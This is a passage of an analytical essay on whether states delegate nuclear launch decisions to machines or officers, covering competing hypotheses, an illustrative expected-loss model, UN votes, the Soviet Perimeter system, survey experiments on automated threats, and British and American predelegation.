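A government might also delegate more to machines without deciding to, by coming to rely on its warning software and cutting the number of watch officers. Horowitz worries here about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement over their own. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice when other, fully reliable information contradicted it.

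The case against automatic launch is strong for a state with a secure arsenal, cautious generals and leaders who listen to them, but much weaker for an isolated ruler with few missiles. The substitution and vulnerability hypotheses predict roughly this difference, so someone who accepts the sceptics' argument for Washington or London can still hold either hypothesis about Pyongyang.

### Separation: nuclear posture says little about machines

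The sceptics' argument does, however, support the separation hypothesis. Horowitz holds that trust matters far more for systems that can launch nuclear weapons than for ordinary weapons. If governments treat nuclear launch as a special case, their choices about it need not indicate anything about how they treat drones or air defences. Navies, for example, automate their missile defences because a human would be too slow, and they have that problem whether or not their governments trust naval commanders with nuclear weapons.

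Israel fits this prediction best. Its civilian leaders appear to keep the armed forces out of nuclear decisions, and those forces use machines widely in conventional war. Money and industry may explain that wide use better than any theory of trust, since states that can build advanced automated weapons tend to build them.

Separation is the hypothesis an analyst could most easily accept by mistake, because only nine states have nuclear weapons, most of them are secretive, and a real connection might not show up in so few cases.

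The influence may also run the other way, from machines to command postures. Horowitz argues that automated conventional forces could make wars so fast that leaders fear losing before they have time to decide anything. They might then predelegate authority to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning of attack. An analyst who found automated forces and nuclear delegation in the same states could then wrongly conclude that the posture came first.

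### A worked example

The hypotheses are easier to compare with numbers. The ones below are invented, and so is the model. Suppose a leader faces a crisis and can keep control of the nuclear weapons, give it to an officer or give it to a machine. Each option has one way of going wrong:

- Central control fails if the enemy cuts the leaders off before they can order retaliation. Call the chance of this *q* and the loss *V*, with *V* = 100. The expected cost is *q* × *V*.
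- An officer may launch without permission. Call the chance *u* and the loss *W*, with *W* = 2,000. The expected cost is *u* × *W*.
- A machine may launch on a false alarm. Call the chance *f*. The loss is again *W*, so the expected cost is *f* × *W*.

*W* is much larger than *V* because an unwanted launch starts a nuclear war, whereas a failure to retaliate when leaders are cut off happens in a war that has already begun.

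Suppose a state under serious threat has *q* = 0.10 and can use a machine with *f* = 0.004. The expected loss is 10 under central control and 8 with the machine. If the state trusts its officers, with *u* = 0.002, the expected loss from delegating to them is 4, so it should do that. If it distrusts them, with *u* = 0.02, that loss is 40, so the machine is the best option and substitutes for the officers.

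If the threat recedes, so that *q* = 0.01, central control has a loss of 1, the lowest of any option, however good or bad the officers are. This is the vulnerability hypothesis, that a secure state has no use for the machine. A slightly worse machine also changes the result. Under serious threat, a machine with *f* = 0.006 has a loss of 12, compared with 10 for central control, so a leader who distrusts the officers should keep central control and accept the danger of decapitation.

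In general, the machine is the best choice only if *f* is smaller than both *u* and *q* × *V* / *W*, which with these values is *q* / 20. Only a leader who both distrusts the officers and fears being cut off should therefore automate, so substitution and vulnerability are parts of one explanation rather than rivals. The need for both worries may be why India's early vulnerability did not lead it to give up control.

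Carry-over also assumes that the institutions that make officers reliable make machines reliable too. Suppose the state with trusted officers can build a machine with *f* = 0.001. The machine's expected loss is then 2, lower than even those officers'. If the state with distrusted officers is just as bad at building machines and gets *f* = 0.04, its machine has an expected loss of 80, which is too high to justify using it. Whether carry-over or substitution is right therefore depends a good deal on whether the same institutions produce reliable officers and reliable software. States can buy software abroad, or hire a small team to write it, more easily than they can reform an officer corps, which favours substitution. But a state that punishes people for reporting faults will probably have trouble with both its officers and its software.

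The model's most serious omission is that a machine may fail to fire when it should. If it failed in 30 per cent of the cases in which leaders had been cut off, the state under serious threat would have to add 0.10 × 0.30 × 100 = 3 to the machine's total, bringing it to 11 and making central control the better choice again. Officers may also refuse to fire, which Horowitz thinks is one of the things autocrats fear. The model also ignores the domestic power that officers gain from holding nuclear weapons, which may worry a nervous ruler more than an unauthorised launch. It leaves out deterrence as well. An enemy who knows about an automatic trigger may decide not to attack, which would lower *q*. Finally, it treats the options as exclusive, although a state can combine them, for instance by having a machine release the weapons to officers.

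Nobody knows the real values either, and very small differences in them can change the decision. In the example, raising *f* from 0.004 to 0.006 reverses it. A thousand crises would produce about four false launches at the lower rate and about six at the higher, which is too close to tell the rates apart with any confidence. No state will face a thousand nuclear crises, so leaders will have to act on their impressions of the machine.

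Horowitz describes three stages in how such impressions change. People first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it less than it deserves, often after accidents, and finally learn roughly what it can do. The danger of reckless automation is greatest in the first stage, when, in the model's terms, leaders underestimate *f*. Horowitz also reports research with Lauren Kahn which found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. If governments are like individuals in this respect, which is very uncertain, a state that is new to military AI may be more willing to automate than one that has had years of disappointments with it.

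### Published claims and inferences

Horowitz defends the vulnerability hypothesis in both articles. Horowitz has also published the substitution argument, but as a claim about autocracies, without deriving it from command postures. Linking it to posture is an inference that combines it with Arceneaux's finding that threats to a regime lead to tighter control. Carry-over is entirely an inference, since it takes political scientists' theories of trust in officers and applies them to machines. Separation gets some support from Horowitz's view that militaries hold nuclear systems to a stricter standard, though Horowitz does not conclude that the two fields are unrelated.

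No published study appears to have tested whether command postures predict machine delegation. Even on the broader question of how AI affects nuclear stability, Horowitz writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment", and he leaves the claim about vulnerable states to be settled in the coming years. All four hypotheses are therefore reasoned guesses, two of which can be traced to a named author.

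### How to measure machine delegation

A test needs some measure of how much each state delegates to machines. Three candidates are the weapons a state has in service, its government's stated policy, and its votes at the United Nations.

Weapons in service are the best evidence of how much a state trusts machines, because the state pays for them and relies on them. But crews can often switch between modes, and as Horowitz points out, an outsider cannot see how much a system does on its own. Open societies publish more about their weapons, so a simple count will make them look more automated than closed ones. It will also make rich states look more trusting than poor ones. A fairer measure compares how much a state lets its machines do with how much its technology would allow. For nuclear systems there may be nothing to count, because governments hide the relevant software more carefully than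 almost anything else.

Official policy is easier to find, but its wording can leave gaps. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase that does not cover the warning that informs the decision. France and Britain have gone further and promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. That would seem to cover warning, though each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

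Official statements can also exaggerate how much a state has automated. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that to gain an advantage over an enemy, a state might automate its launch procedures or threaten to do so. A government that wants others to believe in its automatic retaliation has reason to announce it whether or not the system exists. So official statements may understate delegation to machines when they promise human control and overstate it when they threaten automatic launch.

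UN votes are useful for comparing states because every state votes on the same text on the same day. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. In the resolution, which Mexico proposed, member states demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI would not start decisions on nuclear use by itself. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to a commentary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

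The other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft by the treaty's expert group, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook at the treaty's review conference that November.

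The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia did the most to weaken the outcome. For nuclear-armed states that the press did not name as opponents in November, the table gives their position from earlier rounds.

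| State | Vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Stance in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Opposed binding rules in November 2026 |
| Russia | Against | Opposed binding rules in November 2026 and held up the agreement |
| United Kingdom | Against | Argued in earlier rounds that existing law was enough |
| France | Against | Proposed with Germany and others in 2022 to ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest |
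| China | Abstained | Said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which it defined narrowly |
| India | Abstained | Argued in earlier rounds that a binding treaty was premature |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Has called for a binding ban since 2013 |
| North Korea | Against | Not a party to the convention |
| Israel | Against | Opposed binding rules in November 2026 |

The nuclear vote only partly fits carry-over. Britain and France, the regional powers that Arceneaux classes as delegators, voted against the resolution, as did the United States, while India and China, which keep tight control, abstained. But Israel also keeps tight control and voted against. The British, French and American votes are poor evidence that these countries want machines in charge, because the three are allies that often vote together on nuclear questions and had all already promised human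 control. The resolution also covers the whole command system and asks governments to publish how they control it, and a government could object to either while meaning to keep its promise.

The American reasons for opposing the resolution, as far as they are known, had little to do with trust in machines. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. The association sees the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. Abstentions are no clearer as a sign of trust in machines. India abstained, yet in 2026 it told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it believes in human control over nuclear decisions. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age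 of AI*, finds the same conviction in the resolution.

Votes also change faster than weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed Russia, North Korea and Belarus as the only opponents of that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with China, India and Israel among those abstaining. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. A year later, Israel and the United States voted against a similar resolution, and India no longer abstained. These three states are unlikely to have changed their weapons that much in a year, but the United States did have a new president.

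The consensus rule in Geneva makes governments' positions harder to infer. One objection can block an agreement, so a government that privately agrees with Russia can stay silent and let Russia take the blame. Its silence is therefore not evidence that it supports a treaty. Command posture is an awkward explanation for the open opponents, because Arceneaux's decision tree leaves out two of them, the superpowers, and gets the third, the regional power Israel, wrong. All three make and sell a lot of weapons, as Reuters notes, and that probably explains their opposition better than command posture does.

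Of the three measures, a state's weapons deserve the most weight and its votes the least. Votes are useful mainly when they contradict a government's stated policy, because the contradiction is a reason to look more closely at the weapons it has built.

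## The Soviet Union and Russia: the Perimeter system

The Soviet Union is the only state known to have given part of its nuclear launch chain to a machine. In the mid-1980s it put Perimeter, nicknamed Mertvaya Ruka (Dead Hand), into service so that its missiles would still receive a launch order if an American strike killed the leadership. Perimeter was secret, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officials, who disagree on important points.

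Arceneaux's decision tree yields no prediction for Moscow, but the known command arrangements show that its leaders wanted to keep control. Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) describes Kazbek, the computerised system through which Russia's leaders would release nuclear weapons. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", and missile command posts need a code from at least two of the three. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* distinguishes these authorising codes from the enabling codes that somebody must type in before a missile can fire, and concludes that military commanders have more power over a launch than the president. A Russian interviewed by PBS described further barriers, including a launch procedure divided among two to four people, but said some officers knew the equipment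 so well that they could do things without their command finding out.

### From the switch to the command rockets

The fullest public account is by Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build Perimeter. It describes five steps:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
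2. Sensors on the ground register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If the readings point to a nuclear strike, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff's war room. If a link works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody is presumably alive to give the order.
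4. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The person on duty decides whether to launch. If the answer is yes, command rockets take off from hardened silos and radio launch orders to the weapons that have survived.

The person in the bunker might be a minister sent there during the crisis or, Thompson suggests, a 25-year-old junior officer. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three duty officers were there. The rockets were modified intercontinental missiles that carried powerful transmitters instead of warheads. According to Ryabikhin, they could pass the order to submarines as well as silos, and the land-based missiles could be fired even if their crews were dead.

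On this account, people controlled the first and last decisions, and everything between them was automatic. Perimeter was therefore not machine delegation as defined here, since a person still had to decide to launch. But the machine used sensors and timers to determine whether and when that person received launch authority, which leaders elsewhere grant by predelegation.

### Was there a button?

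Yarynich insisted that the people in the bunker had a real choice about whether to launch. If there were explosions and all communications were broken, he told Thompson, they "can—I would like to underline can—launch". He said designers had proposed several systems that would have launched without any human involvement, and the high command had rejected them all.

Other former officials remembered it differently. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with Soviet planners, conducted for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which run Russia's land-based missiles, said that a system then in place would launch every remaining missile automatically, without anyone pushing a button. He said it was off except in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's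 Central Committee on strategic arms, also described an automatic trigger. Leaders at the centre would unblock it, and sensors would then fire the command rockets on their own.

Viktor Surikov, whose team designed the sensor trigger, contradicted both men nine months later. He told Hines and colleagues that his institute's director and the party secretary in charge of military industry had approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then apparently chief of the General Staff, turned it down and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had himself told the interviewers that the trigger was in service.

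General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, sided with Surikov. He said the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

Yarynich's version is the most likely. Surikov had no obvious motive for denying that the army had adopted his own invention, and Danilevich and Yarynich agree that the military refused a fully automatic trigger. Korobushin and Kataev may have described a design as if it were the finished system. The question is still open, because the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are summaries based on notes, and some Western analysts concluded that the automatic trigger did become operational.

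If Surikov is right, the industrialists and the party were ready to automate the launch and the generals stopped them. Horowitz expects the same kind of conflict over AI, between eager governments and cautious soldiers. Surikov's account also fits the inference from Sagan that officers resist machines that would replace them, although the only reasons on record for the generals' opposition are danger and unreliability.

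It is unclear how much protection the duty officer provided. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if an earthquake, a power cut and a computer virus together made the system register a war. Yarynich replied that a human could still prevent a launch. But that officer would be alone underground, with sensors tripped, timers running and a checklist to follow. Petrov, the officer who doubted the computer warning in 1983, had a live chain of command above him and could wait for evidence that the attack was real. The officer in the bunker would hear nothing from Moscow, just as he would after a real attack. When asked whether he would press the button himself, Yarynich said he could not say.

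### Why the Soviet Union built it

The strongest motive was fear of decapitation. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that from Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards, Soviet leaders were afraid that American missiles could kill them within minutes. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that through the mid-1970s and up to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing to strike first.

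He also said the leaders would have little time to decide. Satellites could detect a US missile launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military considered the attack confirmed only after radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed about a minute to prepare for launch. Leaders could therefore take more than ten minutes to decide and still fire in time.

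The Pershing II missiles that the United States began installing in West Germany in December 1983 threatened to remove even that margin. Thompson reports that Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between first radar contact and impact. Kataev pointed out that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only sensible targets were the leaders in Moscow. But the Pershings cannot have been the original reason for the system, since Kataev dated the command rockets to the early 1980s and the fear of such a strike was older.

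Soviet communications were also weak. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had tested missiles for the Soviet armed forces, called them the country's "Achilles' Heel" and recalled that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles, while research institutes had estimated 6 and 10 per cent. Soviet leaders doubted that a launch order would reach their forces, even though by Kalashnikov's count they had 2,558 launchers in 1975 and the United States had 1,710.

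A second motive was to relieve the pressure to launch on warning, that is, to fire before incoming missiles land. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, both told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet side, or as Zheleznyakov put it, "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, sure that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Detecting a nuclear explosion at home is much easier than confirming a distant launch.

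This explanation comes from people with an interest in making the system look sensible, but it is plausible. The dread was real. According to a general who was present at a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and asked whether this was definitely an exercise. Alexei Kosygin, then prime minister, strongly opposed launching on warning. The explanation also accounts for the secrecy, which would have been a mistake if the aim were to frighten Washington. However, although Perimeter gave leaders the option of waiting, it does not seem to have changed the main plan. Korobushin said that the chief aim of his control systems was to launch as soon as the other side's launches were detected, and Surikov said that well-informed leaders preferred to strike first because they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and respond.

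No interviewee named reluctance to give commanders launch power in peacetime as a reason for building Perimeter, so it has to be inferred from the rest of the system. The codes, the divided launch procedure, and the fact that Perimeter stayed off until a senior official activated it all suggest such reluctance. Korobushin also said that missile units in danger of being overrun had standing orders to destroy their weapons rather than fire them. Cold War France, by contrast, wanted its First Army to threaten to fire in that situation.

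### Distrust or vulnerability?

Vulnerability best explains why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Soviet officials talked about American first strikes, short flight times and bad communications. The system's design matched those worries, since it came into play only if the links to the leadership had failed. The case also illustrates Horowitz's point that insecurity depends on what leaders believe, because an outsider counting missiles in 1975 would have judged the Soviet force secure.

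Substitution explains the narrower question of why a machine rather than a general held the conditional permission. The United States also feared decapitation, and Thompson notes that it had similar components, including command rockets and sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. It never joined them into one system, because it feared accidents, and relied instead on airborne crews who had the authority and the means to launch. Of the two countries, the one with tighter central control thus chose the machine. But two cases can't show that distrust made the difference, and Perimeter was an odd choice for a regime afraid of its soldiers, because it would ultimately have handed the whole arsenal to one of them. The Soviet leaders seem to have trusted an officer with the weapons only after their own deaths.

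The design of the early-warning system reflects distrust of operators' competence rather than fear of a coup. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Soviet warning satellites first planned a visual channel, so that an operator could help assess a possible attack alongside the automatic channel, but later eliminated it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. The obvious counterexample is Petrov's correct judgement in 1983 that a satellite warning was a false alarm.

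Perimeter is consistent with the worked example in the previous section, in which only a leader who both feared being cut off and distrusted the officers delegated to the machine. But Perimeter combined the two delegates by using a machine to determine when to rely on an officer.

### Perimeter today and Russia's other automated weapons

Perimeter outlived the Soviet Union. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin reports that the defence ministry's website describes it as a system for managing a massive retaliatory strike. Officials have said little about how it works. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software runs its central component, and warns that most accounts of Perimeter are based on rumour. In 2009 Pavel Podvig, a specialist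 on Russia's nuclear forces, considered it "just another cog in the machine". Yarynich believed that engineers were continually upgrading the system.

Russian politicians have also used Perimeter as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

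Russia is reducing the number of people between the order and the missile. Ryabikhin describes a new generation of Russia's command system that can send combat orders directly to the launchers and change the targets of some missiles. Leaders still decide whether to launch, so the system automates only the execution of orders, which fits the substitution hypothesis.

In conventional war, Russia's forces in Ukraine have relied heavily on the Lancet, a loitering munition whose operator usually picks the target, while software can keep it on course in the final dive. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that Russia was also using a drone called the V2U that could search for and choose targets on its own. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam. That is reason enough to use such weapons,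 however much a government trusts its officers. The Russian evidence on conventional weapons therefore favours the separation hypothesis.

### Calls for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American specialists on deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), they reasoned, much as the Soviets had, that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, and that an enemy might cripple the command system before the president could act.

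The proposal shows that fear of decapitation can make automation attractive even in a country with a large submarine force and a long record of trusting its officers. It remains a minority view. Even scholars who see benefits in nuclear uses of AI, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, want a human in the loop for targeting and launch. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces and communications needed for retaliation, which would reduce the fear that makes automation attractive.

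### Threats that a leader cannot take back

Everything so far concerns retaliation. A government might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable, including a threat in support of aggression.

A nuclear-armed state may not believe a threat against it, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed much of the theory of nuclear bargaining, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to prevent a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automatic launch system could work the same way. A computer does not take the cost of a nuclear war into account unless somebody has programmed it to.

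Perimeter could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it. The system was so secret that Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when it was created, said nobody had told him about it. Publicly committing Moscow to retaliate therefore cannot have been among its original purposes. Yarynich thought it could still deter future enemies if Russia publicised it.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the baseline version the warning was vague. In another version Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon and kept the launch decision for himself. In the automated version Putin made the same threat, but an AI system would carry it out if Russia's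 sensors detected the forbidden missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was switched on.

In the two public surveys, run on Prolific, everyone read the baseline version and then one of the two explicit threats, assigned at random. The members of parliament, recruited by the polling firm YouGov, read all three versions, with the explicit threats in random order. The second and third surveys used milder wording that omitted the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the explicit threat under Putin's control.

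| Respondents | Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | Higher |
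| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points fewer would defy it | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Making a threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they increased respondents' support for military spending and reduced their support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects.

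Members of parliament did not find the automated threat more believable, yet fewer were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, or that an unprecedented machine gave them a better excuse for backing down. Neither explanation has been tested. The effect was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and it comes from 117 people imagining a crisis.

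In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz restated the findings for a wider audience. They put the effect on the public's belief in the threat at over 13 points, a little above the 12.3 of the first survey, and call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They also discuss bluffing, which the experiments had ruled out by having intelligence agencies vouch for the system. A government is unlikely to show an enemy the source code to prove that its system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have such a system would be easier to believe from an autocracy known to distrust its army. If so, the conditions behind the substitution hypothesis would make a real system more likely and a bluff more convincing, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart.

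### False alarms and hacking

Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems. They point to the false warnings of the Cold War and to failures of modern software, such as the automated flight-control system that contributed to the fatal crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Selective data can also skew a computer's results. The Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike and fed it mainly information that confirmed Soviet suspicions. The resulting bias contributed to the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983.

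False alarms would be a greater danger in the experiments' hypothetical Russian system than in Perimeter. Perimeter needed evidence of nuclear explosions, a loss of communications and a human decision. The hypothetical system would fire on detecting missiles or strike aircraft, which in the middle of a war are far more common than nuclear explosions and far easier to mistake for something else. The coercing state would have to accept that risk for as long as the threat stood. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident may itself help to persuade the other side to back down.

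An enemy or a third party might also hack the system, to start a war or to prevent retaliation. Disconnecting it from the internet would not be enough. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet malware to damage Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, which was isolated from the internet. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

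## The United Kingdom and the United States: trusted officers and a promise of human control

Britain has let its officers hold usable nuclear weapons for as long as it has had them, and during the Cold War the United States gave several senior commanders advance permission to use theirs. According to the carry-over hypothesis, states that trust their officers also trust machines, so both countries should trust machines too.

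### Britain's bombers and submarines

From 1956 to 1969 Britain relied on bombers such as the Valiant and the Vulcan. Arceneaux describes how little prevented their commanders from launching a nuclear attack. The chief of the air staff could send the bombers up without asking the prime minister, and once airborne they would either attack or fly to a holding area and wait for instructions. The Royal Air Force had every component of the weapons. It kept the fissile cores in a locked container, in a different compound from the bomb casings, but it controlled both compounds, and the bombs had no electronic locks.

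Since 1969 Britain's independent nuclear force has consisted of submarines, with at least one always on patrol. Official doctrine reserves the decision to fire for the prime minister, but the crew needs no code to launch. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence argued that coded locks are irrelevant on a submarine because so many people have to act together to launch a missile. Members of the Royal Navy said that its officers "should be trusted".

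Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" telling submarine commanders what to do if their crews can no longer reach any political leader. Every boat carries a copy in a safe. The letter determines whether the crew has the authority to fire, but they have the capability either way. If a prime minister wrote "do not retaliate", only discipline would stop them from firing.

With the letters, Britain also addresses the awkward question of how much to reveal about predelegation. An enemy who knows that such instructions exist can't count on decapitation to prevent retaliation, but one who knows their terms might find a way round them. Britain publicises the letters' existence but keeps their contents secret, and Feaver and Geers note in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that presumably nobody ever reads them.

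A British commander has to work out whether the leaders are gone, reportedly partly by checking things such as whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, whereas Perimeter had sensors for this.

Arceneaux explains Britain's posture by the last step of the decision tree, the military's organisational autonomy, because the earlier steps don't apply. The English Channel and NATO's armies on the continent protected Britain from a quick defeat, and nobody at home threatened the regime. British politicians set the broad aims and the size of the defence budget and left doctrine to the armed forces. They did much the same with nuclear weapons. In 1948 they asked the chiefs of staff how to bring the weapons into the services, and the chiefs passed the question to a committee of senior officers only. On the military's advice, the air force took custody of all the components and treated them like any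 other equipment. The chiefs later argued that bombers should be able to mobilise before ministers approved, and Bomber Command received an order to that effect in 1954.

In the early 1960s the chiefs worried that the procedures were ambiguous and asked for a review. The review confirmed that only the prime minister could authorise nuclear use, and that officers would keep the ability to act if political command broke down.

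This is good evidence for Arceneaux, since it shows officers writing rules that favoured them. They may also have had a more practical motive. The air force practised getting its bombers airborne within a four-minute warning, which left little time to telephone Downing Street. British leaders had delegated before they feared for the arsenal, but a commander with four minutes would want permission in advance however safe the force seemed.

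The ministry's argument about crew numbers is more relevant to machines than either explanation. British governments accept submarines without locks because a launch takes many people, any of whom might refuse. Software that did the crew's work would remove that safeguard, so Britain's reason for trusting its officers is also a reason to keep machines out of nuclear launches.

### American predelegation

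In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" ruled out a decision by the president. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked the Pentagon to brief every commander who received the authority, so that all would understand it the same way.

The worry was justified. General Curtis LeMay, who led the bomber force, had argued since 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if Washington were destroyed, and he came to believe that he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing its aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. That would be a pre-emptive strike, which goes far beyond acting because the president can't be reached.

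According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had this authority during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in case the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

Most of this was secret until 1998, when researchers published the first sixteen declassified documents. Later releases included a plan called Furtherance, which provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. In October 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changes so that commanders could respond against one of the two countries alone and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Furtherance showed that predelegation had gone much further than scholars had tended to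 think. They had seen it as a measure for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers. On paper the plan was nearly as drastic as Perimeter, though it had no sensors or timers and relied on a general to carry it out.

Feaver and Geers think predelegation was better than the alternatives. The constitutional line of succession runs through politicians who might all die in one attack, and few of them would know the war plans. Passing command down through the Pentagon could leave several people each believing they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. Predelegation costs almost nothing, and the president can make it as narrow as necessary and revoke it once communications are restored.

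Delegating launch authority to a commander only works if the commander has everything needed to give a valid order, so an unauthorised order from that commander would look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command. A coded lock defeats the purpose of delegation unless the commander also holds the code.

The United States nevertheless spread such locks through its arsenal. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Most other weapons got locks over the following decades, with the missile submarines getting theirs last, in the 1990s. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the predelegated authority. Officials were still debating predelegation as an option in the 1980s, and the public does not know whether any predelegated authority remains. American presidents thus seem to have relied on their officers' restraint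 much less at the end of the Cold War than in 1957, while British prime ministers relied on theirs as before.

### From nuclear weapons to cyber operations

Feaver and Geers published their chapter in 2017 in a book of analogies for cyber conflict. They asked whether commanders who defend computer networks also need permission in advance, so the chapter is an earlier attempt to understand a new technology by comparing it with nuclear command.

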